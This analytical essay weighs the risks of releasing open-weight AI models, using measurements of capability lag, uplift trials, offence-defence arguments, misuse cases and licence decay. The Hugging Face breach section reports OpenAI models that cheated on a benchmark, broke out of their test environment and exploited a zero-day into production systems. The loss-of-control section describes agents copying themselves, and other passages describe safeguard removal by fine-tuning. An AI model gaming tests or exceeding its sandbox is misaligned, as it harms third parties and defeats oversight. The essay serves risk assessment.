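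The procedure also doesn't settle whether to release a model. It gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it covers only dangers somebody has thought of.

### Whether comparable help is already available

People who use marginal risk to defend a release usually argue as follows:

- People who want to do harm can already get comparable help elsewhere.
- The new model therefore adds little to the harm they can do.
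- A release that adds little risk is acceptable, given its benefits.

The marginal risk of a release depends on what the new model is compared with. Web search is a weak baseline now that models can write and test code by themselves. Closed models are the most capable alternative, but their hosts' controls limit what an attacker can get from them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these controls work. The fairest comparison is with the best open-weight models already public, because they have no such controls.

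The best open models trail the best closed ones by a period called the open-weight lag. During that period, comparable help is available only through closed models, subject to their developers' controls. Epoch AI estimated the lag in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

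"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and because closed developers don't always release their best models.

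*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. AISI also ran models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on the network as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and none of them has defenders who fight back.

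| Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

AISI and Epoch AI disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, while Epoch AI's estimate of four months was slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. The lag also varies by skill, so a general figure is a poor guide to any particular danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

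AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, had made in April 2026. A later test suggests that the strongest open model hadn't caught up. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits and attacks.

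AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without controls. An open release that matches a closed model ends this period, so it can add risk even if it adds no new capability.

An open-weight release may also make attacks cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the average cost at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The difference matters to an attacker who plans to try thousands of targets.

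### What OpenAI found when it trained gpt-oss to do harm

Before releasing a model, a developer can at least partly test the claim that it adds little to existing danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, considered this inadequate because it measures the model as released, and a determined attacker would change it first. They therefore modified the model themselves, as an attacker would.

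The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build an equally good model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

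They then trained the model for two kinds of harm:

- For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering specialist questions. Some of the questions were laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes for it to find.
- For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

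Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most someone could get from the hosted model by tricking it.

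In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but usually by a small margin, and its lead was statistically clear only on a test of troubleshooting lab work. On four more tests, run with help from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

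The extra training made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Every version did worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible, and published the weights in August 2025.

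Epoch AI's index supports the view that gpt-oss was not ahead of other open models in general ability. gpt-oss scored 140.8, compared with 145.8 for an Alibaba model released the month before, although the margins of error overlap.

#### What the test could miss

Some flaws in the comparison made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. The researchers retrained gpt-oss for harm but tested the other open models more or less as published. Correcting this would have strengthened OpenAI's case for release, which makes the conclusion more believable.

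Other flaws could make the test understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the kind of biology text OpenAI had filtered out. The weights will also remain public while tools and training methods improve, so a test from 2025 can't establish the worst case for 2027.

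The closed model, o3, was also a lenient standard because the public never had access to it without refusals. If attackers could get much less from the hosted o3, gpt-oss added more to their options than the comparison suggests. OpenAI chose the tests, the comparison models and the standard for its own product, though SecureBio provided some outside check on the biology results.

#### Why large models need this kind of test most

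A developer that skips this work and tests only the released version will underestimate what an attacker can do with it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this underestimate in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and they published software that estimates it. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, then tested the models' knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. The gap was wider in larger models.

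A likely reason is that small models have little dangerous ability for refusals to mask, while larger models have more. Frontier models are larger than most of those in the study, so refusal tests are probably least informative for the models that could do the most harm. But the safety gap compares a model only with itself, so a model with a large gap can still have low marginal risk if an equally capable model is already public.

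### Whether good test scores mean real help

These tests all measure what a model can do, but marginal risk depends on what people manage to do with it. In biology, the two can differ widely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models up to 60% above its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. That could mean a novice with such a model can do an expert's work, or only that the model is good at answering questions.

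In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The internet-only group served as the baseline that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing from many studies.

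For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that serves as a laboratory tool. The participants had a well-equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or teacher, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

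The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage.

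After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the task results in a statistical model and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so language models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The participants' chat records suggest why high test scores didn't lead to finished experiments. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices couldn't recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells.

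#### How far the result reaches

The trial can't rule out that language models help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The participants also differed from a real attacker in ways whose combined effect is hard to judge. They were given a laboratory and materials, and they did the steps as separate exercises, which was easier than a real attempt. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, could not study at home, and had less reason to persist than an attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to notice a model's mistakes and ask the right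 follow-up question.

The trial also used only models from 2025, which are now out of date, and participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, about level with GPT-5's 150.0. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much the open models of early 2026 help a novice beyond what the internet provides, but it is a poor guide to stronger models. It did not compare open models with closed ones, so it can't show what open weights in particular add.

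### When small additions accumulate

Even if a developer shows convincingly that its model adds little risk, whether the release is acceptable depends on how much risk already exists and how many more such releases will follow.

Take an invented series of five open models, each better than the last, and set the risk before the first one at 100. Each release raises the risk by 10% over what it was just before:

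100 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 161

Each of the five developers can truthfully report an increase of 10%, but together they have raised the risk by 61%. If the original risk is set at 100 and a government had decided beforehand to accept at most 130, the third release would exceed that limit by raising the risk to 133. The third developer would see nothing unusual, because it compares its model with the second one, which is now part of the baseline.

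Bengio and colleagues described this as a "boiling frog" scenario in the 2025 edition of their report. The remedy is to measure each release against a fixed standard as well as against the latest models. Wallace and colleagues recommend the same, and warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step. Notably, this warning comes from a developer that had just justified a release on the grounds that its marginal risk was small.

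Bengio and colleagues point out that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If defenders in the example cut the risk by 10% after each release, it ends at 95, slightly below where it started. Anyone who relies on this argument has to show that defences are improving at that pace, but hospitals and small companies are often slow to fix known flaws.

#### If an equal model is already public

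Developers can make the strong counterargument that withholding a model does not lower the risk if an equally capable one is already available for download. An attacker would use the other model, and honest users would lose a competing model or a version better suited to their needs. This holds even if the existing risk is intolerably high. In the example, if the second to fifth models were only as capable as the first, they would add no risk and the total increase would be 10%.

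The reply is weaker when the equal model is expected but not yet public. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each publishes because it believes the other is about to. Each can claim that its release made no difference, yet the models became public only because both reasoned this way. Even if a rival would publish four months later, holding back would give defenders four more months to prepare.

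Two models with the same test scores can also differ in practice. Wallace and colleagues note that one may be easier to fine-tune, easier to run or less likely to make things up. A model that needs only a single chip, for example, could give many more people an ability that previously required a rack of chips. The reply is therefore sound for a model that follows others of the same strength and cost, but it can't justify the release that sets a new level.

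### Testing in proportion to the risk

Few developers could afford to test every model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and doing so would be wasteful for a small model well behind the others. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out a general way to decide how much testing is enough. It recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones, such as long realistic tasks with access to tools, if early results are unclear or worrying. Testing stops when evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

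Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and reserve the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open models that surpass them. This is a sensible use of limited resources, but the comparison only measures relative capability. As closed models become more dangerous, open models that stay four months behind become more dangerous too, while their ranking stays the same. A developer that relied on this comparison alone would repeat the mistake of the five developers in the example, so it also needs a fixed level of capability that triggers full testing.

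Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation methods were largely designed for closed models and overlook risks specific to open ones. They reviewed the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their standards (PE1 to PE4), and most met none. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. So for most open models, nobody has properly tested the claim that a release adds little risk.

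## Attackers and defenders with the same model

A release that helps attackers can still reduce total harm if it helps defenders more. A bank's security team, for example, can download the same weights as the people trying to break into the bank. The offence–defence balance is the net effect of giving both sides the same model. It favours offence if expected harm rises and defence if expected harm falls.

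For any one kind of attack, expected harm is a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies, and 10% succeed, resulting in 100 break-ins. A developer then publishes a strong model, which the attackers use to automate their work and make 2,000 attempts a year. Some companies use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, which cuts the success rate against them to 4%. Against the other companies, the attackers' better tools raise the success rate to 15%.

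- If every company uses the model, there are 2,000 × 4% = 80 break-ins.
- If half of them do, there are 1,000 × 4% + 1,000 × 15% = 190.

Break-ins fall below the original 100 only if at least 91% of companies use the model. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot predict whether its release will favour attackers or defenders, because that depends on how many companies adopt it.

Instead of giving the model to both sides or neither, a developer can keep it closed, sell access to defenders and try to block attackers. This would be better than releasing the model if hosts could reliably tell defenders from attackers, and much of the dispute is about whether they can.

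### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The best-known case for the defenders' side is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It also argues that public weights let many researchers look for weaknesses in the models themselves and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The letter admits that developers lose control of the weights they publish and that modified copies are hard to trace.

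Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply three days later. He agrees that open weights expand access to AI and give customers more control. But he rejects the assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. His main example is biology, where he worries that attackers would have a strong advantage.

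Each side is partly right about safeguards. Because the inventors of two defences against tampering had published the protected models, Qi and colleagues could show that the defences were weaker than claimed. But finding a fault doesn't repair the copies people already have. Someone running a faulty copy of ordinary software is usually the one in danger and wants the update, whereas someone running a faulty AI model may be an attacker who prefers the faulty version.

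Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), both still depend on selling closed models, as Anthropic does. Their support is therefore harder to explain by self-interest, but signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model. Anthropic, the only leading closed developer that declined to sign, is preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars.

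The letter calls on policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. Amodei asks them to keep powerful chips out of China, stop companies from using closed models' answers on an industrial scale to train other models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### Why software can favour defenders

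Programmers who find a flaw in software can fix it and copy the corrected version to a million machines at almost no cost, so one repair can protect everyone who uses the software. They can also check new code with a model before publishing it, when attackers can't yet reach the code. If this check finds most of the flaws that attackers would find with the same model, attackers will have less to exploit.

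These advantages matter only if people install the patches, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that Chinese-linked groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a proof of concept, a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. A hospital that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks. A model may help the software's maker write the patch sooner, but the hospital still has to test it and find a time to restart its machines.

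A public model also increases the number of capable attackers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open weights let a wider range of people automate attacks and carry them out at scale. Attackers can target the organisations that are slowest to patch, so the average quality of defences may be a poor predictor of the damage.

It is well documented that attackers move quickly once a flaw becomes public. It is still conjecture that models will eventually remove flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, although the mechanism is plausible. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders some extra time, but only if the companies hosting those closed models let defenders use them.

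### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack on its own systems. The attack came from OpenAI's models, which were trying to cheat on a benchmark while OpenAI tested their hacking ability. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that these models broke out of the test environment, exploited a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) and got into Hugging Face's production systems.

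Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Its security team wanted a model to analyse the evidence, which included real attack commands and code for exploiting flaws. The team first tried hosted frontier models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The hosts' guardrails blocked the requests because they resembled an attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that these models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then used GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, to understand the scope of the attack.

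Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then replaced the affected credentials, tightened access to its computing clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes. These are ordinary security measures, so GLM-5.2 helped mainly with the investigation.

The breach supports the letter's claim that defenders sometimes need a model whose rules they control. Hugging Face signed the letter and its business depends on open models, so it had an interest in publicising GLM-5.2's role. But the problem it describes is real, because the same attack code can come from an attacker or a victim trying to understand it.

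As an alternative to publishing weights, hosts could approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, much as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI switched off filters for the participants in Hong and colleagues' biology trial. A large bank could probably arrange this, but a small company is less likely to have done so before an attack and may not have time to apply during one.

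The breach is also some evidence that hosted controls help. OpenAI concluded in a technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but if it is right, the attack went as far as it did partly because the test lacked protections that customers normally can't switch off.

### Why biology may favour attackers

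Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defending against such a weapon, by contrast, would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

A vaccine is much harder to distribute than a software patch. Scientists must identify the virus, design a vaccine and test it on people. Companies must then manufacture billions of doses, and health services must give them to people one at a time while the virus keeps spreading. AI might shorten the design stage, but most of the delay comes from the later stages. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Some defences, such as screening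 orders for synthetic DNA, can be in place before an attack, so the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how well governments prepare.

Defenders' slowness is documented, but how fast an attacker could move is still conjecture. Amodei himself presents it as a worry and says that testing should settle the question. An attacker also has to do physical work, and the 2025 models in Hong and colleagues' trial did not clearly help novices complete it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, treats a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as credible, but its nine predictions are about an event that has not happened.

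The blogger Scott Alexander expects a small AI-assisted bioterrorist attack to give warning before a catastrophic one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents outside state programmes is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will panic and ban dangerous models after the first small attack. He therefore thinks opponents of open weights should save their political capital for risks that would give no such warning.

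Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages. His historical evidence also fits Amodei's scenario poorly. Anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person, so the failures of people who used them are weak evidence about a pandemic virus. A ban after the first attack would come too late for any dangerous model people had already downloaded.

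The letter discusses attackers and defenders only in cybersecurity and never mentions biology, so its signatories could be right about hacking and Amodei about viruses. But a developer publishes a single set of weights, which may contain both abilities. The developer could partly solve this problem by removing dangerous biology, where defenders are slowest, from the training data and leaving in the programming knowledge that defenders need.

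### What attackers have done with open models

Security companies have found attackers using open-weight models, most often DeepSeek's. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign, begun on 17 October, in which the Chinese-linked group Vapor Panda combined DeepSeek and another commercial language model with ARTEX, a program that gives models hacking tools and divides an attack among several AI agents. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as finding that the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations and that one ARTEX controller directed attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies.

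Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a human operator still directed the agents, stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese while they tried one route after another. In a single intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had broken into and was active in nine organisations, fewer than 5% of those targeted, though CrowdStrike may have missed some. The techniques were familiar. Against a Greek government body, for example, the agent used authentication keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably never replaced the keys, and doing so would have blocked that route without any help from AI.

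Another case had an even lower success rate. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, summarises a July report by Palo Alto Networks about a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent an instruction through the messaging app Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek. The agent then found systems and chose exploits by itself. It targeted more than 460 systems, but many attempts failed because the exploits didn't match the systems' configurations, and the researchers confirmed only three breaches. In both campaigns, AI seems to have helped mainly by letting attackers make many attempts with little effort. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring, because the attacker can add more targets.

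The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found a similar pattern over a longer period. It reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. TeamT5 says hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly capable, cheap to run and has weak safeguards against hacking. The firm had recorded no attack with the stronger Kimi K3, which it believes costs too much for hackers to run. Cost may therefore delay the misuse of the largest open models, even after anyone can download them.

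None of this shows how much the attackers gained from open weights. DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers, which an attacker could use without downloading anything. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* adds that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the tool's documentation. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private but left its hosted service equally permissive, some of these attacks could have happened in much the same way.

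#### Why closed models dominate the record

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. But the record may understate criminal use of open-weight models, because companies that host closed models can see what their customers do and often report misuse themselves, while nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer.

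| Recorded misuse | Model | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and romance scams run from Cambodia | ChatGPT | OpenAI, the host |
| Work that could support biological weapons | Claude | Anthropic, the host |
| Moving around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems | Claude Code | TeamT5 |
| Building software to decrypt stolen Signal messages | ChatGPT | CyCraft, a security firm, using screenshots from a public shared drive |
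| Espionage campaign by Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified model | CrowdStrike |
| Attack on more than 460 systems | DeepSeek | Palo Alto Networks |

In the DeepSeek cases, outsiders had to discover the attacks and then work out which model the attackers had used. TeamT5 says it couldn't always identify the model, even when it had evidence of an attack. A fraudster who uses a private model to write messages may leave no evidence that AI was involved.

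Known cases could overstate closed models' share of criminal use if hosts detect misuse of closed models more often than investigators find misuse of open ones. For example, if criminals used each type 100 times, and hosts detected 30 of the closed-model cases while investigators found 3 of the open-model cases, closed models would account for 30 of the 33 known cases, or 91%, even though criminals used both types equally.

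The size of the bias is unknown, and criminals may use closed models more. TeamT5 says Chinese hackers want Western models but have to work harder to get past their safeguards. Defensive use of open models is probably underreported too, since a company that quietly stops an attack has little reason to announce it. The record therefore shows that people misuse both kinds of model, but not which kind they misuse more or whether open weights help attackers more than defenders.

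### Loss of control

A model could also do harm that nobody intended. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues goals its operators didn't choose, and they can't stop it. Developers try to prevent this through alignment, or training a model to act as they intend.

Nobody can guarantee that an open-weight model will stay aligned, because users can undo alignment training just as they can undo refusals. If an agent built on an open model got out of control, no company could switch off every copy, and the agent could start new ones on other computers by downloading the public weights. An agent built on a closed model would first have to get the weights off the developer's servers. Amodei lists serious alignment problems among the dangers that may be greater with open weights.

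The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* concedes that agents using closed models have caused some of the most disturbing incidents, and argues that developers should have to reduce such risks whether or not they publish the weights. The breach shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent a loss of control, although OpenAI could still restrict or retrain its models afterwards because it had not released them.

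Alexander accepts that open-weight models can't be permanently aligned, but thinks the danger of an AI takeover from them is limited. He argues that nobody knows how to align AI reliably, so closed developers don't yet have a solution that open models could undermine. If they find one, he expects their models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which roughly matches measurements of the open-weight lag. Aligned closed models could use that time to warn people about the dangers of the next open models and help them prepare. He also points out that most people who download a model can use it but can't improve it as a frontier company could.

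This argument depends on closed developers solving alignment first. If they don't, their lead only means that the most capable unaligned models are closed. The time people need to prepare also depends on the threat. Six months may be long enough to repair important software, but it is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine if a runaway system helped to release a virus. The lead has held for the past few years, but it could end if closed developers slow down or open ones find a cheaper way to make progress.

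Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, judge that there isn't enough evidence that open weights add to the risk of losing control of AI. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it fits the record, since the clearest incident so far involved closed models. The argument that open weights add to this risk rests instead on what people could do with the copies they download. That is a reason to test for the danger before releasing a more capable model, because the weights would already be public by the time an incident happened.

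## Enforcing limits on use after release

Much of the misuse people worry about is already illegal. Fraud is a crime whether or not a language model wrote the emails, and some developers add rules of their own about what people may do with their weights. But a rule limits what people do only if somebody can enforce it, which takes four things:

- a rule that covers the conduct
- a way to detect that somebody has broken it
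- a person or company to hold responsible
- a sanction that costs them something

Enforcing a limit on use requires a rule, someone to check for violations, a way to identify the violator, and a penalty. When somebody runs a model on their own computer, a rule may still apply, but usually nobody is checking for violations and there is no way to identify the user. Licences, hosting platforms, tracing techniques and liability law each fill some of these gaps, mostly for users who aren't trying to hide.

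### Licences and use policies

A licence is the developer's permission to use the weights on certain conditions. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, and the developer can make it part of the licence.

Meta's licence for Llama has both commercial conditions and forbidden uses. According to tianpan.co's *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026), the licence doesn't cover companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. A clause in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, requires products above a certain monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Commercial conditions like these are fairly easy to enforce, because companies that large are easy to find and have money to lose, and anyone can check whether a product displays the name. A ban on writing malware is much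 harder to enforce, because the developer can't see what people use the model to write.

The developers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, published its weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit what people use the model for. But *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that people must accept a use policy before downloading the model from Hugging Face. Hugging Face records each agreement, so the developers have a list of the accounts that accepted. However, Apache 2.0 lets any of those people pass the weights on to others who haven't agreed to the policy.

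The Japanese project LLM-jp releases its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, without restrictions on use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence, so restrictions can burden responsible users without stopping misuse.

Most popular models now come without a ban on harmful uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 top models on Hugging Face have permissive open-source licences. Another 17.8% have custom licences that include a use policy, and 3.4% are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular uses. A developer who picks a standard open-source licence therefore has no use restriction to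 enforce, and someone who writes malware with the model doesn't breach the licence, though they may break the law. The website veda.ng reports that DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence with R1 and that Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4.

If a model does have a use policy, the developer has to go to court to enforce it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that many open developers would face substantial legal barriers to doing so. It also predicts that private companies will comply anyway to avoid legal risk. A licence therefore has the most influence on people who are unlikely to do serious harm. The same caution can put honest companies off using a model. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the open-source software company Red Hat, says that unfamiliar and unclear restrictions create a legal risk that a real open-source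 licence doesn't.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

Licences lose influence as people modify models and publish the results. For example, one person might fine-tune Llama for legal work, another might compress that version to fit on a laptop, and a third might merge it with a different model by combining their weights. Each derivative inherits abilities from the previous one through its weights, but a use restriction stays visible only if each publisher repeats it on the new model's page.

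*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often publishers do this. The study used records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face, collected in October 2025, which contained 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was derived from. It followed the 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions on harmful use through up to ten steps of modification.

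The share of descendant models that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about an eighth would still show one after four steps. Most of the loss looks like neglect rather than evasion, since missing information was the most common problem in later generations. Merging restricted models with unrestricted ones gives people an excuse to choose the looser terms, but only 6.6% of these merged models had a permissive licence.

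Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could work out from public information which rules apply to a model. After one step, this was possible for only 38% of descendants. The share sometimes exceeded half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because by then at least 80% of models can't be judged. The term makes the problem sound further off than it is, since most models already can't be judged after one step.

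Xu and colleagues point out that a missing label doesn't cancel a legal duty. But someone who downloads a fourth-generation derivative may have no way of knowing that the duty exists.

Ordinary software seems to lose its licence terms less completely. On PyPI, the main store of Python software, each package lists the others it depends on in a form computers can read. Xu and colleagues rated licences there from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strictest). In chains starting from packages rated 1, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The comparison is loose, because these licences are about sharing source code rather than preventing harm, but it suggests that automatic records would help.

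A platform could insist on better labels, and Xu and colleagues simulated the effect of two kinds of rule:

- **Inherited terms.** A model without licence information takes on the terms of its ancestors. This made no difference when the platform applied it to fewer than half of the unlabelled models, partly because many families have no ancestor with clear terms.
- **Compulsory declaration.** Every model must have stated terms, and the platform treats it as restricted if there is nothing to inherit. Applied to 75% of unlabelled models, this moved the horizon from 7 steps to about 20 on average, although individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

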